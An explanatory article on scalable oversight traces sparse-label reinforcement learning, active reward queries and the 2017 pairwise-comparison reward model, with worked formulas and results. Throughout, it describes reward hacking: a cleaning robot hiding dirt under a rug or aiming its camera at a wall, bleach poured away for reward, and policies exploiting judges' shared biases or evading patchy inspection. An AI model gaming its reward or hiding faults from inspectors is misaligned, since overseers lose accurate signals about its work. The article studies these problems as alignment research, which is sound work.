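# Sparse human feedback and recursive reward modelling as answers to scalable oversight

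## Why human judgement is scarce in training

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where good human evaluation is too expensive to provide often, or where people cannot provide it unaided. It is part of AI alignment, the area of AI safety research that tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as one of five practical problems they considered ready for experiment. Researchers have since developed two successive answers. The first trains a second network to predict human judgements, so that people need to supply only a small number. The second, recursive reward modelling, uses AI systems trained with such networks to help people judge harder tasks. Both grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the scores it receives.

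### Learning by trial and score

Amodei and colleagues illustrate their five problems with a fictional robot that cleans offices, which can also illustrate reinforcement learning. The robot is the agent, the thing that acts. At each step it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and takes an action, such as moving its arm. Its policy determines which action it takes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from the history of actions and observations so far to a probability distribution over the next action. In modern systems a neural network computes this mapping, and training changes the network's numerical weights. An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the dirty office to the moment the robot stops. A reward function assigns a number $r_t$ to each step $t$, and the training algorithm adjusts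 the policy to maximise the average total reward per episode, $r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$. Many algorithms also count later rewards less.

Nobody has to show the robot how to clean. The algorithm lets the policy act with some randomness, compares the scores, and makes the actions behind high scores a little more probable. With a language model, an episode is usually one written answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes a version in which the model writes 16 answers to each question and the algorithm rates each answer against the group:

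$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Suppose four of the sixteen answers are right and score 1, while the other twelve score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets a rating of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then raises the probability of the right answers and lowers that of the wrong ones. If all sixteen get the same score, the algorithm has no difference to learn from and the sixteen episodes are wasted.

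Each update changes the policy only slightly, so training takes many episodes. DeepSeek-AI trained its model R1-Zero for 10,400 updates on 512 answers each, about 5.3 million answers in all. Academic runs can be just as large. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model of only 360 million parameters for 1,500 updates on 32,768 answers each, about 49 million answers to school mathematics problems.

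A further experiment by Sheng and colleagues suggests what all these episodes are used for. They saved the 4.1 million answers that a model of 1.7 billion parameters produced over 1,000 updates, then took the model as it was before the run and trained it merely to imitate the 4,096 answers from the last update. On two mathematics tests it came within one percentage point of the fully trained model. A smaller model needed the answers from the last 50 updates to get that close. Sheng and colleagues conclude that much of the computation goes into discovering better behaviour, and comparatively little into learning it once examples exist. If that is right, the number of episodes will be hard to cut, because the search needs a score for every answer, including the millions that the developer later discards.

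### What it would cost to ask a person

A computer program could check the answers in the runs just described, but there is no answer key for cleaning an office. According to Amodei and colleagues, the robot's owner cares about how happy the user would be with the result after spending a few hours looking at it in detail. Such an inspection would reveal whether the robot had thrown out a stray cellphone along with the candy wrappers or broken something behind a desk. Each verdict is a label, meaning one human judgement used for training. A label can be a score, as here, or a choice between two results.

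A training run of one million episodes is modest beside the ones above. Inspecting each episode for one minute would still take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. A large company could hire enough people to do this, but it would have to pay again for every new run. Amodei and colleagues had a longer inspection in mind. At three hours per episode, the total rises to three million hours, or 1,500 working years.

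Hiring more inspectors does not remove the delay either, because the policy has to learn from one batch of episodes before it can produce the next. If people had to spend three hours on each answer in the 1,000-update run of Sheng and colleagues, 4,096 inspectors working in parallel around the clock would still take 125 days.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues also judged it prohibitively expensive to use human feedback directly as the reward, because some systems at the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They wrote that the amount of feedback would have to fall by several orders of magnitude for training with it to be practical.

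### Proxies and reward hacking

A developer who cannot get human judgement often enough to train on it has to use a signal that is easier to obtain. For the office robot, Amodei and colleagues mention whether the user seems happy on seeing the office and whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Signals like these are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what the developer wants. Writing a more careful formula seldom solves the problem. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how anyone would define "a properly scrambled egg" in those terms.

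Proxies are prone to reward hacking, in which a policy scores well on the reward signal through behaviour the developer did not want. Suppose that in a one-hour episode, the developer gives the office robot one point for each minute its camera shows no dirt. A policy that cleans properly might need 40 minutes to clear the floor and earn 20 points. A policy that sweeps everything under the rug finishes in 10 minutes and earns 50. A policy that points the camera at a blank wall from the start earns the full 60. The algorithm receives only these totals, so once the robot happens to try either shortcut, training reinforces it.

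A sensible proxy can still fail once it becomes the reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine a designer who notices, perhaps correctly, that a cleaning robot's success is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. If the designer then rewards bleach use, the robot can get more reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle from economics that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. The designer saw the correlation in ordinary behaviour, but training searches far outside that range for whatever scores highest. Amodei and colleagues also cite a real case, in which a circuit designed by an evolutionary algorithm was meant to keep time but instead became a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby computer.

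Penalising every surprising strategy would not solve the problem, because some of them are good. Leike and colleagues point to a move by AlphaGo, the Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game. Somebody has to judge whether a surprising strategy is brilliant or degenerate, and for the office robot that means the long inspection the developer was trying to avoid paying for.

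A learned proxy can fail in the same way. A reward model, a network trained on labels to predict how a person would rate behaviour, takes little compute to query. But DeepSeek-AI found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale runs, so it used automatic checks of the answers instead when training on mathematics, code and logic. It did use reward models for general helpfulness, which had no automatic check. It confined the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of 1,700 updates in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking.

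### When more time does not help

For many tasks, the user's considered verdict would be wrong, or no better than a guess, however long the user took over it. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) traces the problem of scalable oversight to two separate difficulties: frequent human evaluation is expensive, as discussed so far, and some behaviour is so complex that people struggle to evaluate it at all.

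Consider a judge who has to score a one-page summary of a novel she has not read. She can see whether the summary is clear and hangs together. She cannot see whether it is true. A summary that names the wrong murderer may read just as well as one that names the right one, and a second hour with the page, or a tenth, will not expose the mistake. Hiring further judges who have not read the book either does not help much. The score that judge $i$ gives to a summary $x$ can be written as

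$$s_i(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e_i$$

where $q(x)$ is the true quality, $e_i$ is that judge's chance error, and $b(x)$ is the error that all the judges share, such as credit for confident prose. Averaging over $n$ independent judges shrinks the chance error roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ and leaves $b(x)$ untouched. A policy trained on the average will therefore raise $q + b$, and it may well find smooth writing easier to improve than accuracy about the plot. The judges' approval has then become a proxy, open to reward hacking like any other.

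The judge in this example can solve the problem by reading the book. The judgement then becomes reliable but takes perhaps ten hours, so one kind of scarcity replaces the other. Leike and colleagues describe a similar case, an agent that writes fantasy novels, where the user must read a whole novel to produce a single score. They also list tasks for which spending more time is not enough. The result may be extremely technical, such as a program in machine code, or it may have delayed effects, as when somebody introduces a new gene into an ecosystem. Finding the right specialist is not always enough either. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) deals with tasks that are beyond the ability of any single expert.

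An experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, contains a case of each kind. They gave paid participants 100 multiple-choice questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, and allowed five minutes per question. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Without assistance, four of the five participants averaged 49 per cent. An educated adult can answer these questions after a thorough reading, so the participants mainly lacked time. Another group answered 100 questions from school, university and professional examinations, many of which call for specialised knowledge. Four of the five averaged 57 per cent, and the more likely obstacle was that they did not know the subject. The averages exclude one much stronger participant in each group, who scored 89 and 84 per cent respectively. The participants were answering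 questions rather than grading a model's answers, but someone who cannot pick out the right answer is poorly placed to grade one.

Expertise does not guarantee sound judgement either. *Confirmation bias* (2025) raises the possibility that even highly trained judges will assume from the start that the model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it. This assumption is another shared error of the $b(x)$ kind. According to the paper, researchers have studied these effects widely in human-computer interaction but rarely in scalable oversight.

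Expensive judgement and unreliable judgement need different remedies. If judgement is reliable but expensive, training has to use fewer labels, as in semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes. If judgement is unreliable, a method that needs fewer labels still reproduces the judges' mistakes, so the labels themselves have to improve. Recursive reward modelling tries to improve them by giving the judge AI assistants.

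The term "scalable oversight" first referred to the problem of expensive human judgement, but now more often refers to the problem of unreliable human judgement. Amodei and colleagues (2016), who also called the problem "scalable supervision", meant an objective that is too expensive to evaluate frequently. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues were defining it as the supervision of systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, although they cited the 2016 paper for the idea. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, likewise reserve the term for models whose capabilities or knowledge exceed the supervisor's. The older sense is still useful. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compare the 2016 and 2022 definitions and argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human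 reviewers long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code was rising while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line.

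## The first framing, 2015 to 2016, as learning from rare labels

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, worked out the first answer in a series of essays, *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, which he published on Medium with a grant from the Future of Life Institute. One of them, *Efficient feedback*, considers a system that answers questions. Developers usually train such a system to imitate answers that people have written. Any answer unlike the human one then counts as a failure, however good it is, so the system cannot learn to do better than the people it imitates. People could instead rate the system's own answers, but those ratings fit only that system, and because its answers change during training, people have to keep rating new ones.

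Christiano proposed training an evaluator to predict the ratings, and using its predictions to train the question-answering system while both continue to learn. Later work calls this evaluator a reward model. He thought the idea was simple to state but probably hard to make work.

Christiano left open whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or judge which of several answers is better. Scores go out of date as the system improves. An answer that earned eight out of ten from a weak system may later deserve four, while a judgement that one answer beats another still holds. *Optimizing with comparisons*, also on Arbital, adds that scores must be sensitive enough to register small improvements but consistent enough that chance variation does not hide them, and that these two demands conflict. With comparisons, the rater only has to look at two outputs side by side. Christiano expected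 this to help most early in training, when all the outputs are poor.

However, comparisons can be circular. A rater may prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no set of scores can represent those preferences. Christiano proposed treating the comparisons as the payoffs of a two-player game in which each player submits an answer and the preferred one wins. If training converges, it converges to the game's equilibrium, which in this example is to give each answer a third of the time. He considered that acceptable for most purposes, since no other answer reliably beats the ones in the mix.

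### Semi-supervised reinforcement learning

Christiano co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and its section on scalable oversight draws heavily on his 2016 essay "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", also from the blog. The name comes from semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In the version that Amodei and colleagues define, the rewards the agent sees serve as the labels, but its performance still depends on all the rewards, including those it doesn't see.

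Suppose the agent runs $N$ episodes. Let $\tau_i$ be the record of episode $i$, $R_i$ its true total reward, and $m_i$ a marker that equals 1 if the agent sees that reward and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm receives every $\tau_i$, but $R_i$ only where $m_i = 1$. It must still find a policy with a high average $R$ over all episodes, including those whose reward it does not see.

In the random variant, the agent sees rewards at random, for example with a probability of 10 per cent per episode. In the active variant, which Amodei and colleagues found the most interesting, the agent requests the rewards that would be most useful for learning. It has to keep both the number of requests and the total training time low.

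The active variant borrows from active learning, which means choosing which cases to have labelled so that each label provides as much information as possible. Suppose the cleaning robot has to learn how dirty a floor its owner will tolerate. It has 1,000 photographs of floors, ordered from cleanest to dirtiest, and the owner accepts every floor up to some point. If the robot asks about the middle photograph, then keeps asking about the middle one of those still undecided, ten questions locate the point exactly. Ten questions about random photographs would typically leave well over a hundred undecided. The advantage shrinks if the owner's answers are inconsistent, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half.

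Amodei and colleagues take as their baseline an algorithm that discards the unlabelled episodes and learns only from the rest, which is generally very slow. If a task takes 100,000 labelled episodes to learn and the agent sees its reward in 10 per cent of episodes, the baseline needs a million episodes. It also saves no human effort, because people still have to label 100,000 of them. A better algorithm has to learn from the other 900,000 as well, and the aim is to learn almost as quickly and robustly as if every episode had a label.

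### Three signals for the cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues say that an important part of the task is finding proxies that predict the reward and learning when to trust them. The cleaning robot could learn that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" approximates the detailed inspection, and later that a check for visible dirt approximates it with even less effort. The table below uses invented costs and counts for a run of one million episodes to show how the robot could use the three signals together.

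| Signal | Human time per use | Number of uses | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed inspection | 3 hours | 200 | 600 hours |
| Asking the user whether the room is clean | 1 minute | 20,000 | 333 hours |
| Camera check for visible dirt | none | 1,000,000 | none |

The total is about 930 hours, against three million for inspecting every episode.

The robot's learning algorithm has to calibrate each signal against the next more expensive one. Suppose the user also answers the question in the 200 inspected episodes, and says yes in 120 of them. The inspector approves 108 of those 120 rooms, and 8 of the other 80. A yes is then worth an estimated reward of 0.9 and a no 0.1. Suppose further that in the 20,000 episodes with an answer, users say yes to 80 per cent of the rooms in which the camera sees no dirt and to 20 per cent of those in which it does. For an episode with nothing but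 a clean camera image, the estimate is

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

while a visibly dirty room gets 0.26. The camera separates good episodes from bad ones less sharply than the user does, but it still ranks them correctly, and it does so a million times at no human cost.

This calculation assumes that once the user has answered, the camera image carries no further information about what an inspector would find. Sweeping dirt under the rug breaks this assumption, because the camera shows a clean floor and the user says yes, but the inspector disapproves. If the early policy rarely did this, the 200 inspections contain few examples, and the estimate of 0.9 describes behaviour that training is about to replace. As rug-sweeping becomes more common, the true value of a yes falls but the estimate stays the same. The developer therefore has to spread the inspections over the whole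 run. A few of them may then teach the model exceptions, such as that a clean floor counts for little when the rug is lumpy.

### Whether rare inspection encourages transparency

Amodei and colleagues suggest that a sparse but reliable measure of approval may give an agent an incentive to communicate and be transparent, as well as reducing the number of labels needed. An agent that seldom sees its true reward benefits from easily obtained feedback about whether its decisions will earn a high reward. They conclude that the agent would avoid hiding a mess under the rug, because doing so would break the link between the user's reaction and the real reward.

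Part of this argument concerns punishment. Suppose an inspector gives 9 points to an honestly cleaned room and 2 to a room with dirt under the rug, if she finds it. If she misses it she gives 10, because the robot used the time it saved to polish the desks. With a probability $d$ of finding the dirt, hiding earns on average

$$2d + 10(1 - d) = 10 - 8d$$

This is less than 9 only if $d$ is greater than one in eight. The formula does not include how often she inspects, so if the episodes are chosen at random, inspecting 1 per cent of them instead of 10 per cent slows the learning but does not change the average reward of either strategy. The incentive therefore depends on how reliable the inspections are.

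The inspector has to be good enough, though not perfect, at catching every trick the policy can find. If she always looks under the rug and never behind the radiator, hiding dirt behind the radiator earns 10 points every time, and further inspections of the same kind would reinforce hiding it there. The argument gives no protection for a task like judging a summary of a book she has not read, where she cannot see the error.

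The other part of the argument, about information, assumes an agent that plans ahead for the value of feedback. Such an agent would have a reason to be transparent, since transparency keeps the user's reactions informative and so improves later training. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm gives the policy no credit for this, and designing an agent that plans ahead this way is a research problem in itself.

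### Ways to use the unlabelled episodes

Amodei and colleagues list four possible approaches to semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The simplest is supervised reward learning, in which the developer trains a model on the labelled episodes to predict reward from what happened. The model then fills in the missing rewards, and less certain predictions get less weight. Amodei and colleagues call this potentially "eminently feasible" because many reinforcement learning algorithms already fit a very similar predictor for internal use. Daniel and colleagues had done something similar in 2014, when they had people evaluate how well a robot grasped objects and trained the robot with a learned model of those evaluations.

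Semi-supervised or active reward learning trains the same kind of predictor with fewer labels. The agent might learn to recognise salient events and ask what reward they earned. In the video game *Space Invaders*, it could ask how many points it got on the frame where an enemy ship blew up, and then ask about a bigger ship.

The remaining approaches use the unlabelled episodes to learn how the environment behaves. Unsupervised value iteration starts from the Bellman equation, by which the value of a situation $s$ is the reward there plus the expected value of the situation that follows, $s'$:

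$$V(s) = r(s) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

Suppose labelled episodes show that an emptied bin is worth 1 point. If picking up the rubbish bag leads to an emptied bin 80 per cent of the time in unlabelled episodes, the robot can value picking up the bag at 0.8 without anyone labelling it. Unsupervised model learning instead uses all the episodes to build a model of the environment, so the agent can predict an action's consequences before taking it. Both techniques make better use of known rewards, but the robot cannot learn from either that a stray cellphone does not belong in the bin.

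Besides semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the paper considers distant supervision, in which people provide aggregate facts about the system's decisions, or rough hints, instead of judging individual decisions. Language researchers had told a program that sentences contain at least one noun on average, or had written rules that each generated many weak labels. For the office robot, a comparable hint might be that one office in twenty contains something a person has lost. Amodei and colleagues note that this approach is difficult to extend to agents, because the statistical methods assume that each example is an independent draw from a fixed source, but an agent's own behaviour determines which examples come next.

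Amodei and colleagues found hierarchical reinforcement learning particularly promising. A top-level agent makes a small number of broad decisions, such as cleaning the kitchen, and delegates each one to a sub-agent, which may delegate further. Each agent rewards the one below it for completing its part. The sub-agents therefore receive frequent rewards even if the human rewards the top-level agent very rarely, and the top-level agent can learn from few rewards because it does not have to learn the details. The oversight problem remains one level down because, as they observe in a footnote, a sub-agent may fail to serve the real goals of the agent above it, just as the top-level agent may fail to serve the human's.

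They proposed starting with standard exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible on a random 10 per cent of episodes. They thought success was quite likely because the rewards are so simple. Atari games would come next, with the agent seeing a few true rewards and otherwise relying on the score on the screen. Researchers could make the game resemble a safety problem by letting the agent alter the displayed score without altering the real one, or by requiring it to pause the game to see the score. The last step would be a task with complicated rewards, such as robot locomotion, where a person could supply the labels directly if learning needed few enough of them.

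### Paying to see the reward

In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) added a fixed query cost $c$ to the active variant. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to incur this cost to see the reward. Rewards count toward the agent's total whether or not it sees them.

They began with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown average payouts. They measured an agent by its regret over $n$ rounds, the amount it falls short of somebody who knew the best machine from the start:

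$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the best machine's average payout, $R_t$ is the payout in round $t$, and $Q_t$ is 1 if the agent pays to look and 0 otherwise. In the ordinary problem, where looking is free, the worst-case regret of the best algorithms grows as $n^{1/2}$. With a query cost it grows as $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, these rates give regrets of 1,000 and 10,000. The rates differ because telling apart two almost equally good machines takes many observations. In the ordinary problem, these add little regret because the worse machine pays almost as much as the better one. With a query cost, each observation adds $c$ to the regret, however small the difference between the machines.

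The best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good, because information loses value as fewer rounds remain. Deciding when to stop is difficult because a single observation rarely changes which machine looks best, so an agent that evaluates one query at a time gives each almost no value and stops too early. Krueger and colleagues estimate how many queries in a row, $\hat m$, it would take to change which machine looks best. The agent keeps querying as long as the total query cost, $c\hat m$, is below a set multiple of the regret it would expect from committing now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, this rule never quite beat the best rival at a given query cost, but it was more robust across different query costs.

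In tasks with several steps, the agent can also save queries by not asking about situations it cannot avoid. Every chess game starts from the same board, so knowing the reward for that position cannot improve any decision. Krueger and colleagues tried rules based on the value of information in three tiny environments. The rules did better in one with many unavoidable situations, but worse in a ten-step chain, where they queried too much. When the penalty for querying was high, never querying did remarkably well in the chain. Krueger and colleagues caution that this was not a rigorous evaluation. They assumed that the human answers at once, which is unrealistic when the agent acts much faster than a person can judge. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, studied the same problem, again in environments small enough to list every situation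 in a table.

### A different use of the same name

Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, cite both Christiano's essay and *Concrete Problems*, but use the term for a different problem. They divide the agent's environments into labelled ones, where the reward is always available, and unlabelled ones, where it never is. A self-driving car, for example, might train with rewards on closed courses and then have to keep learning without them on public roads. The agent can gather unlimited experience in the labelled environments, so the method can use any number of labels, but those labels cover a limited range of situations.

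Finn and colleagues' method first trains a policy in environments where rewards are available, then treats that policy's behaviour as a demonstration of the task. In the unlabelled environments, it alternates between adjusting a learned reward function, so that the demonstrations score well compared with the agent's current attempts, and improving the policy against that function. They compared the resulting policy with one trained only in the labelled environments, and with one trained further on a reward model fitted directly to the labels.

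In four simulated tasks, the policy succeeded 65, 75, 69 and 56 per cent of the time without further training, and 79, 98, 92 and 79 per cent with Finn and colleagues' method. The directly fitted reward model raised success from 56 to 73 per cent when a robot had to jump over walls higher than any for which it had rewards, but lowered it from 65 to 29 per cent when the task was to steer a point around a taller obstacle. These small experiments show that a reward model can be worse than none when the policy reaches situations the labels did not cover. The true reward is not always the easiest to learn from either. A policy with full access to it succeeded only 36 per cent of the time in the obstacle task, and Finn and colleagues attribute their method's advantage there to a learned reward that guides the policy more helpfully along the way.

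### Learning rewards from logged data

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the original problem. It used recordings of a simulated robot arm performing four tasks, such as putting an object into a box, with about 8,000 episodes per task. The arm could not practise further. The algorithm had to learn a reward model from a few labelled episodes, use it to fill in rewards for the recordings, and then learn a policy from the recordings and their rewards.

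In one version, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled every step of some successful episodes as solved or not yet solved, using 28, 16, 19 and 47 episodes in the four tasks. A reward model trained on these labels alone gave erratic results, sometimes no better than a policy that imitated the successful episodes. They then added the unlabelled episodes with a reward of zero at every step. This is wrong for the successes among them, but it gives the model many examples of failure. The resulting policies came close to those trained on the true rewards, and using eight times as many labels made little difference.

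In the other version, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled only whole episodes as successful, 181 to 371 per task. The algorithm treated the reward in these episodes as starting after a certain time. It then split the data in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to correct the labels in the other half. This also came close to the true reward in several cases. They conclude that step-by-step labels are unnecessary with 200 to 300 demonstrations but help with 20 to 50.

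The step-label counts leave out some of the labels the method used. To choose among candidate reward models, Konyushkova and colleagues labelled a further 59 to 101 episodes per task, which brings each total to roughly 100. Each of those episodes could have up to about 400 steps. All the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so they contained no human error. The result also depended on the algorithm that used the reward model. The main algorithm stays close to imitating recorded actions, which limits the damage from wrong predictions. A different algorithm failed completely with a learned reward, although it had reached reasonable scores in two of the tasks with the true reward.

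### The approach that prevailed

In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) still listed semi-supervised learning among the "many problems to solve". Supervised reward learning became the standard approach. The evaluator learned alongside the policy, as he had sketched, and from 2017 it usually learned from comparisons. By 2018, Leike and colleagues were basing their whole approach to alignment on learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training a policy to maximise it.

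Reward modelling probably caught on partly because it was convenient. A reward model produces a number for every episode, which is all an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm needs, so developers could keep the algorithms they had. Reward modelling could also be combined with the alternatives. Active learning can choose which episodes people label for the reward model. Value estimates can draw on unlabelled episodes once the model has filled in their rewards, as in the robot-arm experiments. A predictive model of the environment still needs a source of rewards before the agent can use it to decide what to do.

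## The 2017 reward model trained on pairwise comparisons

In June 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that a few thousand human labels could be enough to train a neural network on tasks that take millions of steps of practice. They trained simulated robots to walk and computer players to play Atari games without giving them any score. People watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its predictions.

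The method is meant for tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot demonstrate it. For example, it is difficult to demonstrate movements for a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. The method is also meant to let people with no technical training give feedback.

### Earlier experiments with human preferences

By 2017, researchers had been training agents on human feedback for about a decade. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) built an agent that learned to predict a trainer's scores for its actions and chose the action with the highest predicted score. In *Tetris*, it was clearing an average of more than 50 lines per game by its third game, and it learned about ten times faster than the best agents without a trainer. However, the trainer had to watch the agent as it played, which is practical only if the agent learns the task quickly.

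Other researchers used preferences instead of scores. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) trained a policy on an expert's rankings of its whole attempts at a task, and used active learning to keep the number of rankings small. *Interactive Robot Education*, by the same researchers, also allowed for experts who make mistakes or lose interest. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) compared short clips rather than whole attempts, but both clips in a pair had to start from the same situation, and a program supplied the preferences in the experiments.

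These preference-based methods relied on features that a programmer chose by hand. Christiano and colleagues replaced the features with a neural network that worked directly from screen images or a robot's sensor readings. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour and colleagues had, but this took less than ten times as much human time because the clips were short.

Two of the three NeurIPS reviewers of Christiano and colleagues' paper found little new in it, and one of them considered it a trivial extension of existing methods. The algorithm does borrow heavily from earlier work, but it remained uncertain whether so little feedback would be enough for modern reinforcement learning.

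### From a choice between clips to a reward

The system consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to maximise the rewards that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons collected so far.

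The processes run asynchronously, so the policy can take thousands of steps between one comparison and the next. Because the reward model keeps learning, the same behaviour may earn a different reward later in training. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose reinforcement learning algorithms that work well when the reward changes.

Each clip lasts between one and two seconds. The person can choose either clip, declare a tie or answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair. The reward model assigns a number $\hat r$ to each step of a clip. Let $\hat R(\sigma)$ be the sum of these numbers over clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

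$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat R(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat R(\sigma^2)}}$$

The 2017 reward model was trained using the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 as a way to turn pairwise preferences into scores. Chess Elo ratings work similarly, because the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

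Suppose the rewards in clip 1 add up to 2.0 and those in clip 2 to 1.0. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 0.73. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that the person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which gives

$$0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.71$$

Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly its predictions fit the answers. For a single comparison, the loss is

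$$-\mu(1)\ln \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] - \mu(2)\ln \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1]$$

where $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose clip 1 and 0 if the person chose clip 2, and $\mu(2)$ is the reverse. For a tie, both are one half. The losses in the example are as follows.

| Person's answer | Loss without the 10 per cent error term | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|
| Clip 1 is better | 0.31 | 0.35 |
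| Clip 2 is better | 1.31 | 1.23 |
| Tie | 0.81 | 0.79 |

If the person chooses clip 1, training widens the gap between the two sums a little. If the person chooses clip 2, training narrows the gap with a stronger push, because the model had given that answer a lower probability. Without the error term, the strength of the push is 1 minus the predicted probability of the answer, so it is 0.27 for clip 1 and 0.73 for clip 2.

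The error term matters most when one clip is obviously better. Suppose the sums are 10 and 0, and the person presses the wrong key. Without the error term, the predicted probability of that answer is about 0.00005 and the loss is 10, so a single slip could distort the reward model considerably. With it, every answer has a predicted probability of at least 0.05, which limits the loss to 3.0. Christiano and colleagues reasoned that people make some mistakes at a constant rate, however much the clips differ.

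The person judges the whole clip, but the policy needs a reward for every step. In a space game, for example, a person might prefer a clip in which an enemy ship explodes. That one answer doesn't show which of the clip's 25 steps made it better. But over hundreds of comparisons, clips with explosions usually win whatever else they contain, so the reward model fits the answers best by giving a high reward to the steps that show an explosion. It can then recognise explosions in the millions of steps that nobody has watched.

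The comparisons do not determine the zero point of the reward. If the reward model added 5 to the reward at every step, the total rewards for two clips of equal length would rise by the same amount and the predicted probability would not change. The system therefore shifts and rescales the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before the policy trains on them.

### Which comparisons to request, and when

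The system normally trains a group of three reward models, called an ensemble. Each learns from a random sample of the comparisons, drawn with replacement, so some comparisons appear more than once and others not at all. The system puts the models' outputs on the same scale and averages them, and the policy trains on the average.

The system also uses the ensemble for a simple form of active learning. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each reward model predict the person's choice, and shows the person the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three models give clip 1 a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the variance is 0.11 and the pair is a good candidate. If all three give it 0.5, they all predict that the clips are about equally good. The variance is then zero, so the system will probably choose another pair.

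Christiano and colleagues described this as a crude approximation. Ideally, the system would estimate how much each answer would improve the policy's behaviour, as Krueger and colleagues had tried to do in much smaller environments. Disagreement among the models does not show whether an answer would change what the policy does.

The timing of the labels also needed care. The policy cannot learn anything useful until the reward model has some labels, but, as with the cleaning robot's inspections, others have to come later to cover new behaviour. Christiano and colleagues therefore gradually reduced the rate of labelling, a schedule they called label annealing. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed the behaviour of an untrained policy. After $T$ frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

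$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

so it fell to half after two million frames and to a third after four million. For the Atari games, the system collected 500 comparisons from an untrained policy and then reduced the rate more slowly. It kept only the latest 3,000 labels for training, so that the reward model would give enough weight to the policy's current behaviour. With real people, the schedule was only approximate, because they worked at uneven rates.

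### Results on robots and Atari games

Christiano and colleagues first used tasks that already had a reward function, so they could measure how well the policy did. They hid the true reward from the agent and removed features of the environment that might reveal it. In the Atari games, they covered the score with a black rectangle. They also hid the ends of episodes, because if an episode stops when a robot falls over, the agent could learn from this that falling is bad.

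"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" compared three ways of training on each task. In the first, people supplied the comparisons. In the second, a program supplied synthetic labels by choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The third, the baseline, was ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward at every step.

Most of the people who compared the clips were contractors unfamiliar with the algorithm. For each task, they received a description of one or two sentences, with brief criteria for judging the clips. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, for example, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and use height to break ties. Before judging an Atari game, they played it for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per comparison on average, so each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

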